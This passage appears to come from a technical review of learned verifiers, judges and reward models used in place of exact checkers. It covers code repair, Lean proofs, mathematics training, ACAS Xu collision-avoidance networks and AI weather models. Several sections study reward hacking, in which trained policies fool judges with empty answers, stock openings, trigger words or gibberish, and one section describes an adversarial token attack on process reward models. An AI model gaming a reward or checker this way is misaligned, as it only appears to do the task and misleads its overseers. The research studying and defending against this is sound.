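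In one pair, both repairs were meant to print the last two digits of a year. The first called `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function. Without the template, the model treated it as the built-in and classified the repairs as equivalent. With the template, the model searched the project and found that the file used a different function of the same name, which takes a date. That function fails when given a number, as running the code would have shown immediately.

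Even with the template, the model classified 17% of the difficult non-equivalent pairs as equivalent. It sometimes stopped tracing too early, or found a difference but dismissed it as irrelevant. When an outside library's source code was missing, it guessed what functions did from their names, much as the Lean feedback model had assumed that a theorem with a natural name existed.

For shorter programs, *CodeScaler* (2026) replaced tests with a learned reward and raised average scores by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points across three training sets, although results fell on one of the four benchmarks. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a reward from static checking, in which a program applies fixed rules to find certain faults in code without running it. This reward improved three of four models and cut training time by up to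 half for some of them. A static check can be exact for the faults it covers, but it is far from a full test of what a program does.

### Where an unsound predictor is good enough

An unsound predictor can still be used to rank candidates if an exact checker examines them afterwards. Milikic and colleagues simulated this on ProofNet, with about 27 candidate proofs per problem. When Lean could check only one proof per problem, the two-stage evaluator's choice was valid for 57.2% of the problems that had a valid proof, compared with 47.9% for a random choice. With eight checks per problem, the success rates were 89.6% and 87.7%. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) describes a search method of this kind that doesn't need calibrated scores, as long as higher-ranked candidates are correct more often. Its reward model helped in mathematics even though its average AUC was only about 0.6.

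Without a later check, the top-ranked candidate is the system's answer. When SWE-RM chose among 32 repairs by the stronger agent, a quarter of its choices failed the benchmark's tests. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (*Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, 2025) used quick filters to remove obviously wrong programs and learned checkers to rank the rest. This was 11.6 times as fast as checking programs with the full test suite, but about 8% less accurate.

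Rejecting candidates early also preserves soundness, though it discards some correct ones. At the error rates measured on the full benchmark, running the two-stage evaluator before Lean would remove about half of the candidates and 2.6% of the valid proofs.

An unsound predictor can supply part of a training reward, but nobody has established a safe error rate. Training succeeded when the predictor's false-positive rate began at 18%, but gave much smaller gains when it began at 37%. The rates also changed during training, which Milikic and colleagues could see only because they could still check proofs with Lean. A developer who uses a learned reward can run the exact checker on a sample of each batch, and stop training or retrain the predictor when the false-positive rate rises.

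An unsound predictor cannot be used for final acceptance when the user needs a guarantee. Speed is also a much weaker reason to use a predictor at this stage, because the exact checker examines only one candidate instead of thousands. Of the 81,660 proofs that Milikic and colleagues collected for their benchmark, only 418 exceeded Lean's 180-second limit. For software, someone has to build a working copy of one project, which may take effort but far less than building thousands for training. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) traces this division of labour to proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which an untrusted producer supplies a program with a proof and a small checker verifies the proof.

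Tests can accept wrong repairs too, so a learned checker may still be useful after a repair has passed them. Raghavendra and colleagues examined repairs that passed the benchmark's tests but scored poorly on their checklist. A language model judged 54% of the checklist's objections useful, most often because the repair had missed the cause of the bug or an unusual case. It judged the rest redundant, too strict or mistaken. If such a checker can only send a repair back for review, its mistakes waste time but cannot cause a wrong repair to be accepted.

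## Training models against generative verifiers and process reward models

Like the learned Lean evaluators, learned checkers of ordinary written answers and proofs can become less reliable as a policy trains on their verdicts, and often no exact checker is available to detect the decline. The damage depends more on whether the policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors than on how often the checker is wrong at first.

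### How training finds a checker's errors

Training reinforces the attempts that score above their group's average. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of this kind, an attempt with reward rᵢ has the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a policy cannot solve a particular problem, but one in 100 of its attempts is a stock phrase that the checker wrongly accepts. Most groups of eight attempts don't contain the phrase, so all eight earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. When a group contains the phrase once, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, the same as if that attempt had been correct. Every update on this problem therefore makes the phrase more likely, although the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers at the start.

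A phrase that fools the checker may earn a reward on every problem, while a correct solution earns one only on the problem it solves. Updates from many problems then push the policy towards using that phrase, and the false-positive rate climbs towards 100% even though the checker has not changed. Once every attempt in a problem's group earns a reward of 1, all the advantages are zero, and the policy stops learning from that problem whether or not its answers are right.

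### More accurate on tests, worse in training

Many developers avoid learned checkers in mathematics by using hand-written rules to decide whether the policy's final answer is equivalent to the one in an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers and found that over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. But the checkers recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on one difficult dataset. For example, such a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

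To recover these answers, the researchers built a hybrid checker in which a small language model rechecks any answer the rules reject. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on each checker's verdicts. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid's advantage of 2.3 percentage points took about a quarter more training time. On general science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, the advantage was 3.6 points.

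Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a generative verifier for the hybrid, starting from the same small model. On answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. But it did worse in training. After about 450 iterations the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the reference judge, found fewer and fewer correct answers. The policy had started to submit single symbols or long strings of meaningless text. Even the policy's best checkpoint scored only 55.6%, barely better than one trained on the rules alone.

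This was hard to predict from the earlier tests. Judging by the reported figures, the verifier accepted only a few percent of wrong answers on the dataset used in training, both before and after fine-tuning. But those answers were another model's ordinary attempts at the problems, not symbols or gibberish. The researchers later tried 13 kinds of trick response. Acceptance rates for six representative kinds ranged from 11% to 35% for the fine-tuned verifier and from 5% to 26% for the original model. The policy never exploited the original model in training, and the researchers suggest that the policy may have been too weak to find the tricks.

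The discriminative verifier xVerify accepted about 1% or less of each of the six kinds of trick response. When the researchers trained a policy on xVerify's verdicts, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's scores kept improving. They recommend discriminative verifiers on this evidence, arguing that a trick response can steer the reasoning a generative verifier writes before its verdict.

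That broad conclusion rests on one discriminative verifier, which was twice the size of the fine-tuned generative one and was trained on different data. Other discriminative checkers have failed in training, including the learned test runner that came to accept invalid repairs and the ModernBERT evaluator of Lean proofs. A verifier that resists exploitation may also do little to improve the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

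### Judges that accept empty answers

Much larger judges can fail on equally crude inputs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. A 72-billion-parameter language model was comparing the policy's responses with reference answers, and the responses had shrunk to under 30 tokens. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of them had become the same short opening phrase.

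The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening, presented as answers to questions from five benchmarks. The table compares the share of these responses that each judge accepted with its accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted (average) | Empty answers accepted (worst case) |
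|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| 7B model fine-tuned as a judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The judges' accuracies on ordinary answers differ by at most about three percentage points, so a developer who compared only those figures would have no reason to avoid the most easily fooled judges. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and their rates do not describe current models.

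The rates also depend on how the test is set up. Huang and colleagues' trick responses fooled the same Qwen model only 1.2% of the time on average. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the model's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The share of empty answers it accepted then fell from 79% to 3% on competition mathematics, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. Asking for written reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate from 67% to 51% for this model but raised it from 13% to 40% for a smaller one.

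The researchers trained the judge in the last row on the 160,000 examples used for the judge above it, plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as incorrect. Most of the resistance came from the original examples, since the same base model accepted 12.6% of empty answers before fine-tuning and 1.1% after training on those examples alone. They tested the new judge on fixed responses but did not train a policy against it.

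Gupta and Joshi describe a similar repair, fine-tuning the judge on inputs known to fool it, that researchers did test in training. Without it, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into producing empty outputs. Across two datasets, eight runs collapsed without the repair, and none of them did with it. A new search still found inputs that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so a policy that explored more widely might have found such inputs too.

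### High process rewards with few correct answers

Process reward models score each step, which might seem to leave less room for empty answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the scores of two such models. One, from Skywork, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The other, from Qwen, looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

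The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, which combines two different results. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to write one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop. That sentence contains no error, so a model that penalises only errors gives it the maximum reward.

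To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 during training, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed a larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the policy had learned particular phrasing that the reward model favoured. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for correct solutions to account for most of it.

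The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition with 30 problems a year. A model this small solves almost none of them before training, so even a perfect reward might have raised its accuracy very little. False acceptances also have the most influence on problems the policy cannot solve, because the only answers rewarded there are wrong ones.

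Policies can also exploit process reward models on easier problems. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the accuracy of a policy of the same size on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained on process rewards. In that study, consulting the process reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed prevented the exploitation.

Tiwari and colleagues also attacked the reward models directly by searching for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack raised the average score from a small Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. It failed against the Qwen model, but that model also gave a perfect reward to an empty announcement, so its resistance to this attack did not show that it would be safe to train against.

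### Why the kind of error matters more than the rate

Some researchers have concluded that training tolerates a great deal of checker error. Their experiments mostly used random errors, which do not depend on what the policy writes beyond whether it is correct. With false-positive rate ρ⁺ and false-negative rate ρ⁻, a correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

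J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so the difference J determines how strongly training favours correct ones. If ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, then J = 0.7, and the policy still learns in the right direction but more slowly than with an exact checker. If J = 0, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, training favours incorrect attempts.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a different model collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and penalised the policy for moving far from its starting point, random errors lowered its score by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Errors that slow learning can cause a lasting loss if training stops early.

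A policy can learn to trigger or avoid an error that depends on what it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by introducing them into an exact checker. The task was adding and subtracting a few decimal numbers, so they always knew which answers were right. The table shows the share of correct attempts at 500 new problems after training.

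| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
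| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors did at most moderate harm, even at rates of 50%. Systematic rejections were also fairly harmless, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the policy approached the problem differently with each. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Its accuracy improved until nearly every attempt earned a reward, then levelled off. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program, which it could not run, and made up the output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637, it answered −33.0534. As training rewarded this habit, the policy lost its initial ability to do the arithmetic.

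Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage an exact checker would give to the responses containing it. A positive value means these responses are correct more often than the others. They trained 51 policies, each with a different three-word trigger. Common triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, and common ones with a negative value led to collapse. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear as the policy learned to solve the problems without them. Two triggers had nearly equal conditional advantages, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and the second in 5.9%. The policy with the first trigger reached a final accuracy of 2%, and the policy with the second reached 89%.

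Lowering a checker's error rate can make training results worse. A checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one caused a plateau. When the researchers made it accept wrong answers on only one side, it accepted fewer of them, but the policies ended up less accurate, probably because the reward now pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The harm from an error also depends on the policy. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so the checker's error involving that word did not harm it.

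Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across their 58 studies. They also describe errors that depend on the problem but that the policy cannot trigger at will. In one study, incomplete test suites raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

This evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward was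 accurate, especially when the experiment used only Qwen models.

### Keeping the checker ahead of the policy

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a learned checker can guide training. The team trained a generative verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier had to list any faults and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

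A verifier could exploit this reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing faults to justify it. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the reported faults existed and warranted the score, and included its assessment in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

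The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the researchers kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label each proof, they ran the verifier many times and had the second model check every fault it reported. The proof received the lowest score any report gave it, provided enough reports gave that score and passed the check. If no reported fault was confirmed, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

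Repeated checking helps with faults that the verifier detects only occasionally. If it detects a fault 10% of the time, 64 independent attempts will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if it never detects a certain kind of fault, the process labels a proof with that fault as correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

Human experts graded the final results, so the scores do not depend on the verifier. Using 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each and up to 16 rounds of revision, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, compared with a best human score of 90. For every fully solved problem, the proof had passed all 64 checks, and for the others the model usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The policy had evidently learned to write correct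 proofs and not merely convincing ones. However, Shao and colleagues tested the verifier only against mistakes their own model made in training, not against deliberate attempts to fool it.

Learned checkers also help with answers that rule-based checkers compare poorly, such as matrices, inequalities and piecewise functions. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 answers on which a widely used rule-based checker and the language model o3 disagreed, and human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. The researchers then trained four models on problems with such answers, using a strong language model as the verifier, and improved their average results on a new benchmark by 7% to 18%. Since o3 graded that benchmark, some of the improvement could reflect a preference that language-model judges share. The trained models also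 did better on problems with numerical or multiple-choice answers, which are easy to check exactly, so much of the gain was probably real.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained judges *on-policy*, meaning on responses from the policy they would later judge. This reduces the distribution shift between the judge's training and its use. Policies trained on these judges' comparisons did better than policies trained with rule-based checkers, judges trained on other models' responses, or a larger judge with no special training. These experiments measured final performance, so they cannot rule out an error that the policy would learn to exploit in a longer run. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier seemed sound for the first 450 iterations, but not afterward.

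Most remedies have been tested against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi count seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. The table lists some of the other remedies in their survey.

| Remedy | What researchers tested it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting each update for the checker's known error rates | Planted rejections that depended on answer format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
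| The same adjustment | Wrong answer keys built from the model's own mistakes | Failed, even with the true error rates |
| A small model that reconsiders answers the rules reject | Ordinary wrong rejections | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
| A logic checker that also tests answers on an equivalent problem | Policies that listed cases instead of finding the general rule | Almost no gap between the reward and true performance |

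### Occasional exact checks

A developer who cannot run an exact checker at every training step can still use it at some of them. Egashira and colleagues tried this with the errors they had planted. Where an error had made training plateau, using the exact checker once every ten steps was enough to reduce the effect to a delay. With the "python" error, training still collapsed at that rate, and the researchers prevented the collapse only by using the checker every second step.

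In most cases the policy kept using the trigger even when the remedy worked. It learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every attempt, so only the exact checks influenced training. A developer who looked only at the faulty checker's false-positive rate, which still rose to nearly 100%, would have thought the remedy had failed.

Another way to reduce checking is to verify only one answer per problem. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained models this way on mathematics problems without an answer key. The policy makes eight attempts at a problem, and its most common answer becomes the candidate. An automated system translates the problem and this answer into a Lean statement and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every attempt that gave the candidate answer receives a reward of 1.

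If the search fails, the candidate may be wrong or just hard to prove. The fallback reward, ResZero, then ignores the candidate's popularity and compares the remaining answers with each other. Suppose four attempts gave the unproved answer A, three gave B and one gave C. The rewards are about −0.003 for each A, +0.086 for each B and −0.248 for C, and the eight rewards sum to zero. Training therefore favours B, which is the wrong answer if A was right.

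The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general ability for several sources of reward.

| Source of reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Lean test, with ResZero if unproved | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Lean test, with no reward if unproved | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Language-model judge | 34.0% | 30.9% | 41.6% |
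| Most common answer, without a test | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Lean test, but rewarding the most common answer if unproved | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

The Lean test with ResZero matched the answer key and did better than the language-model judge on all three models, but the smaller differences may not mean much. As described, the last two rows use the same reward, since both always favour the most common answer. So the seven-point gap between them for the largest model must come from variation between runs or an implementation detail.

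Lean's kernel is sound, but the system built around it was not. Chen and colleagues found that 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language-model judge. The system recognised 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge recognised 96.1%. They trace the system's errors to the steps before the proof check, such as the translation into Lean.

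## Neural networks in place of lookup tables and simulators

Lean can check a prover's output before anyone uses it, but an aircraft's collision-avoidance system has to give new advice every second. If a neural network replaces the lookup table that supplies this advice, its errors directly affect the flight path. Engineers can measure those errors by comparing the network with the exact table it copies. In weather forecasting, however, the physics simulator is itself approximate, so a learned substitute can be more accurate than the original.

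### From one table to 45 networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads the development of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). Its designers modelled an encounter with another aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain results. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to fill a table with a score for each advisory in each situation. The system looks up its current situation in the table and picks the advisory with the best score.

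Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table covers 120 million combinations and holds 600 million scores. It takes up over two gigabytes, even after the designers shrank it by a factor of 180, but it would have to be under about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified aircraft computers.

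Julian and his co-authors trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores, but running it took 50 times as long as looking them up in the table. So they split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Together, these take up about as much space as the single network and run slightly faster than the table.

Small errors in the scores can change the advice, because the two best advisories often have similar scores. When trained to minimise ordinary squared error, the single network agreed with only 72% to 74% of the table's turn advisories. Adding a larger penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first raised agreement to between 90% and 94%.

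Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) and found much lower agreement. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn. Overall accuracy can be high despite this gap because "clear of conflict" entries dominate the tables. Some of the disagreement may come from different versions of the table, since their table has far more entries than the one Julian and his co-authors describe.

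A different turn is not always worse, so the developers also simulated millions of encounters. The table below shows how often these led to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come dangerously close.

| System | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 155 |
| Single large network | 1.5 million | 127 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 147 |
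| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 185 |
| 45 networks, easier training data | 10 million | 156 |
| 45 networks, final version | 10 million | 145 |

The first set of 45 networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. Part of the cause was a penalty that made some scores jump, which a network of limited size represents poorly. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with an exact formula when the networks ran. They also adjusted the training to account for corrections the system later makes to the scores. The final version did slightly better than the table, though the difference might be due to chance.

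A network can do better than the table it was trained on because aircraft are rarely at one of the table's grid points. The table uses the nearest point, so its advice changes in steps, while a network's scores change smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network gave its first alert seven seconds before the table did, early enough to avoid a near collision. An earlier paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* by Julian, Lopez and colleagues, warns that its encounters focused on near misses, so the network might give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic.

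### Working backwards from collisions

Simulations estimate how often a system fails, but they can miss rare failures. Many researchers have instead proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for example that an intruder straight ahead always triggers a turn. Each such property concerns one advisory at a time, so proving it does not show that a sequence of advisories will avoid a collision, because each advisory changes the aircraft's position and therefore the next advisory.

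Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the aircraft and the networks together. They started from every possible near collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these into 1,267,200 groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds, headings and previous advisory. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see which of those situations would have produced the advisory that led to the near collision. They kept those situations and went back another second.

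If the search runs out of situations, the system can never reach that group of collisions. If the search gets back to a situation where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. Rounding could create a collision that the real system would avoid, so they replayed each candidate on the original networks and used finer rounding if the collision disappeared.

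Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line. Even so, the search usually found a near collision within a minute. Four of the cases were:

- A slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the two still collided. Extending the system's range might fix this.
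- An intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from its path. The networks turned the aircraft back into the path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, close to the top of the system's range, had a near collision with an intruder that started at a different altitude.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second came too close after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had changed from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but to a network they are opposite ends of a scale.

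The second case shows a weakness of judging a system by total collisions, because a system can prevent more collisions than it causes and still steer a safe aircraft into danger. Networks that give vertical advice can also fail. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives an unsafe example in which a network advised a descent just after advising a climb.

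Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. If the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs had no near collisions at the one-second intervals they checked. The same was true when the two speeds were fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had earlier studied simplified networks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They combined limits on the networks' outputs with limits on how the aircraft could move, and showed how to modify a network's scores until safety could be guaranteed.

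Random testing would probably have missed some of the failures. Tests that find no failures limit how common failures can be, but they don't show where any remaining ones are. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations under the same favourable assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch found about 17 near collisions. With the altitude difference shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, so over 90% of batches would be expected to find none. In the 150 million simulations with a shrinking altitude difference, no near collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

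### How the original table fared

The networks were an early prototype, and Boniol and colleagues describe the operational system as using certified tables. Bak and Tran did not run their search on the original table, so their results do not show how many of the failures came from compressing it. The table might also have a limited range, while the sudden change at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the networks. Outside researchers had trouble comparing the networks with the table. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) reports that the networks' developers could not share the training data for regulatory reasons.

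The tables have faults too. Boniol and colleagues made exact compressed copies of the ACAS Xu tables, checked them against required properties, and found violations. Because the copies are exact, the original tables must have the same violations. A violation shows that a table does not always do what its users want, though it does not necessarily mean a collision.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) had earlier checked the table for airliners, which gives only vertical advice. They proved which positions and speeds make each advisory safe, then compared these safe regions with the advisories in the table. Parts of the table were provably safe, but in other situations following its advice could lead to a near collision. Their method counted an advisory as unsafe if following it indefinitely could cause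 a near collision, even if the system would have changed the advice in time. Some of their counterexamples may therefore be harmless.

No table could pass a test that required zero collisions, because no advice will keep two aircraft apart if they are flying head-on and are already too close to manoeuvre. The table was designed to make collisions unlikely while limiting unnecessary alerts, so a network that copied it perfectly would have the same faults and compromises.

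### Keeping the table where the network is wrong

A *safety net* combines a network with the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. If the current situation is on a list of these exceptions, the system uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's. A better network needs a shorter list, but even with a poor network the combined system is correct in the sense that it agrees with the table.

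In the first version, from 2021, researchers divided the possible inputs into boxes and used formal verification tools to find every advisory the network could give within each box. If they could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, they kept the table's entries for that box. The guarantee covered every point in a box, including those between the table's grid points. But they applied the method only to aircraft at the same altitude with fixed speeds, which already required 304,000 boxes.

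In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues checked individual grid points instead. They ran the networks on every point and stored those where the advisory was wrong. They used two simplified public systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice.

| System | Points the networks got right | Size of networks | Size of exceptions | Total |
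|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals would fit on current aircraft computers. The study compares them with at least 4 GiB for a table-based ACAS X, but that table covers a much larger problem. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds and has only about 2.2 million grid points. Storing the advisory at each point in one byte would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. The same method would take about 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues note that their results do not predict the size of a full system. They estimate that a more compact list of exceptions would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

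Real aircraft are usually between grid points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before using the list or the network. It therefore always gives the same advisory as a table that rounds the same way, but it can differ from a table that interpolates between points. It also loses any advantage the network had over the table, because it treats every disagreement between them as an error.

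Rounding the inputs makes a network much easier to check, even without a backup to catch its errors. Jia and Rinard trained two networks on a public version of the table that included several speeds, and the networks matched 96.9% and 98.5% of its entries. Rounding left each network with only 860,672 possible inputs, so they could run it on all of them in under a second. A developer could use those results to check any property of a single advisory exactly.

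The tables can also be compressed without introducing errors. Boniol and colleagues used *binary decision diagrams*, which reach an advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. When two branches would lead to the same advisories, the diagram stores only one. For one of the five tables, this reduced nearly 90 million entries to 483,638 tests.

These diagrams store only the best advisory, and so do Christensen and colleagues' safety nets. The original system also uses the scores, because its sensors are imperfect and the intruder may be in one of several places. Suppose two positions are equally likely. In the first, turning left scores 10 and turning right scores 9, while in the second they score 0 and 8. The average scores, 5 and 8.5, favour turning right, but the best advisories alone would be left for the first position and right for the second. An exact copy of the advisories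 is therefore not enough to reproduce what the system does in flight.

### Forecasting record-breaking weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations of motion to calculate how it changes. It has to simplify processes too small for the grid, and it starts from incomplete measurements. AI weather models learn from past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model. They are much faster, and many are more accurate on average than physics-based models. But they are trained on only a few decades of examples, so they might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in the record.

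Zhang et al. (2026) compared three AI weather models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked at places where heat, cold or wind broke the local record for 1979–2017. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang et al. concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented weather.

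In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) that this comparison was between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome.

Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. If a model forecasts m, its expected squared error is

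5 + (m − 39)²,

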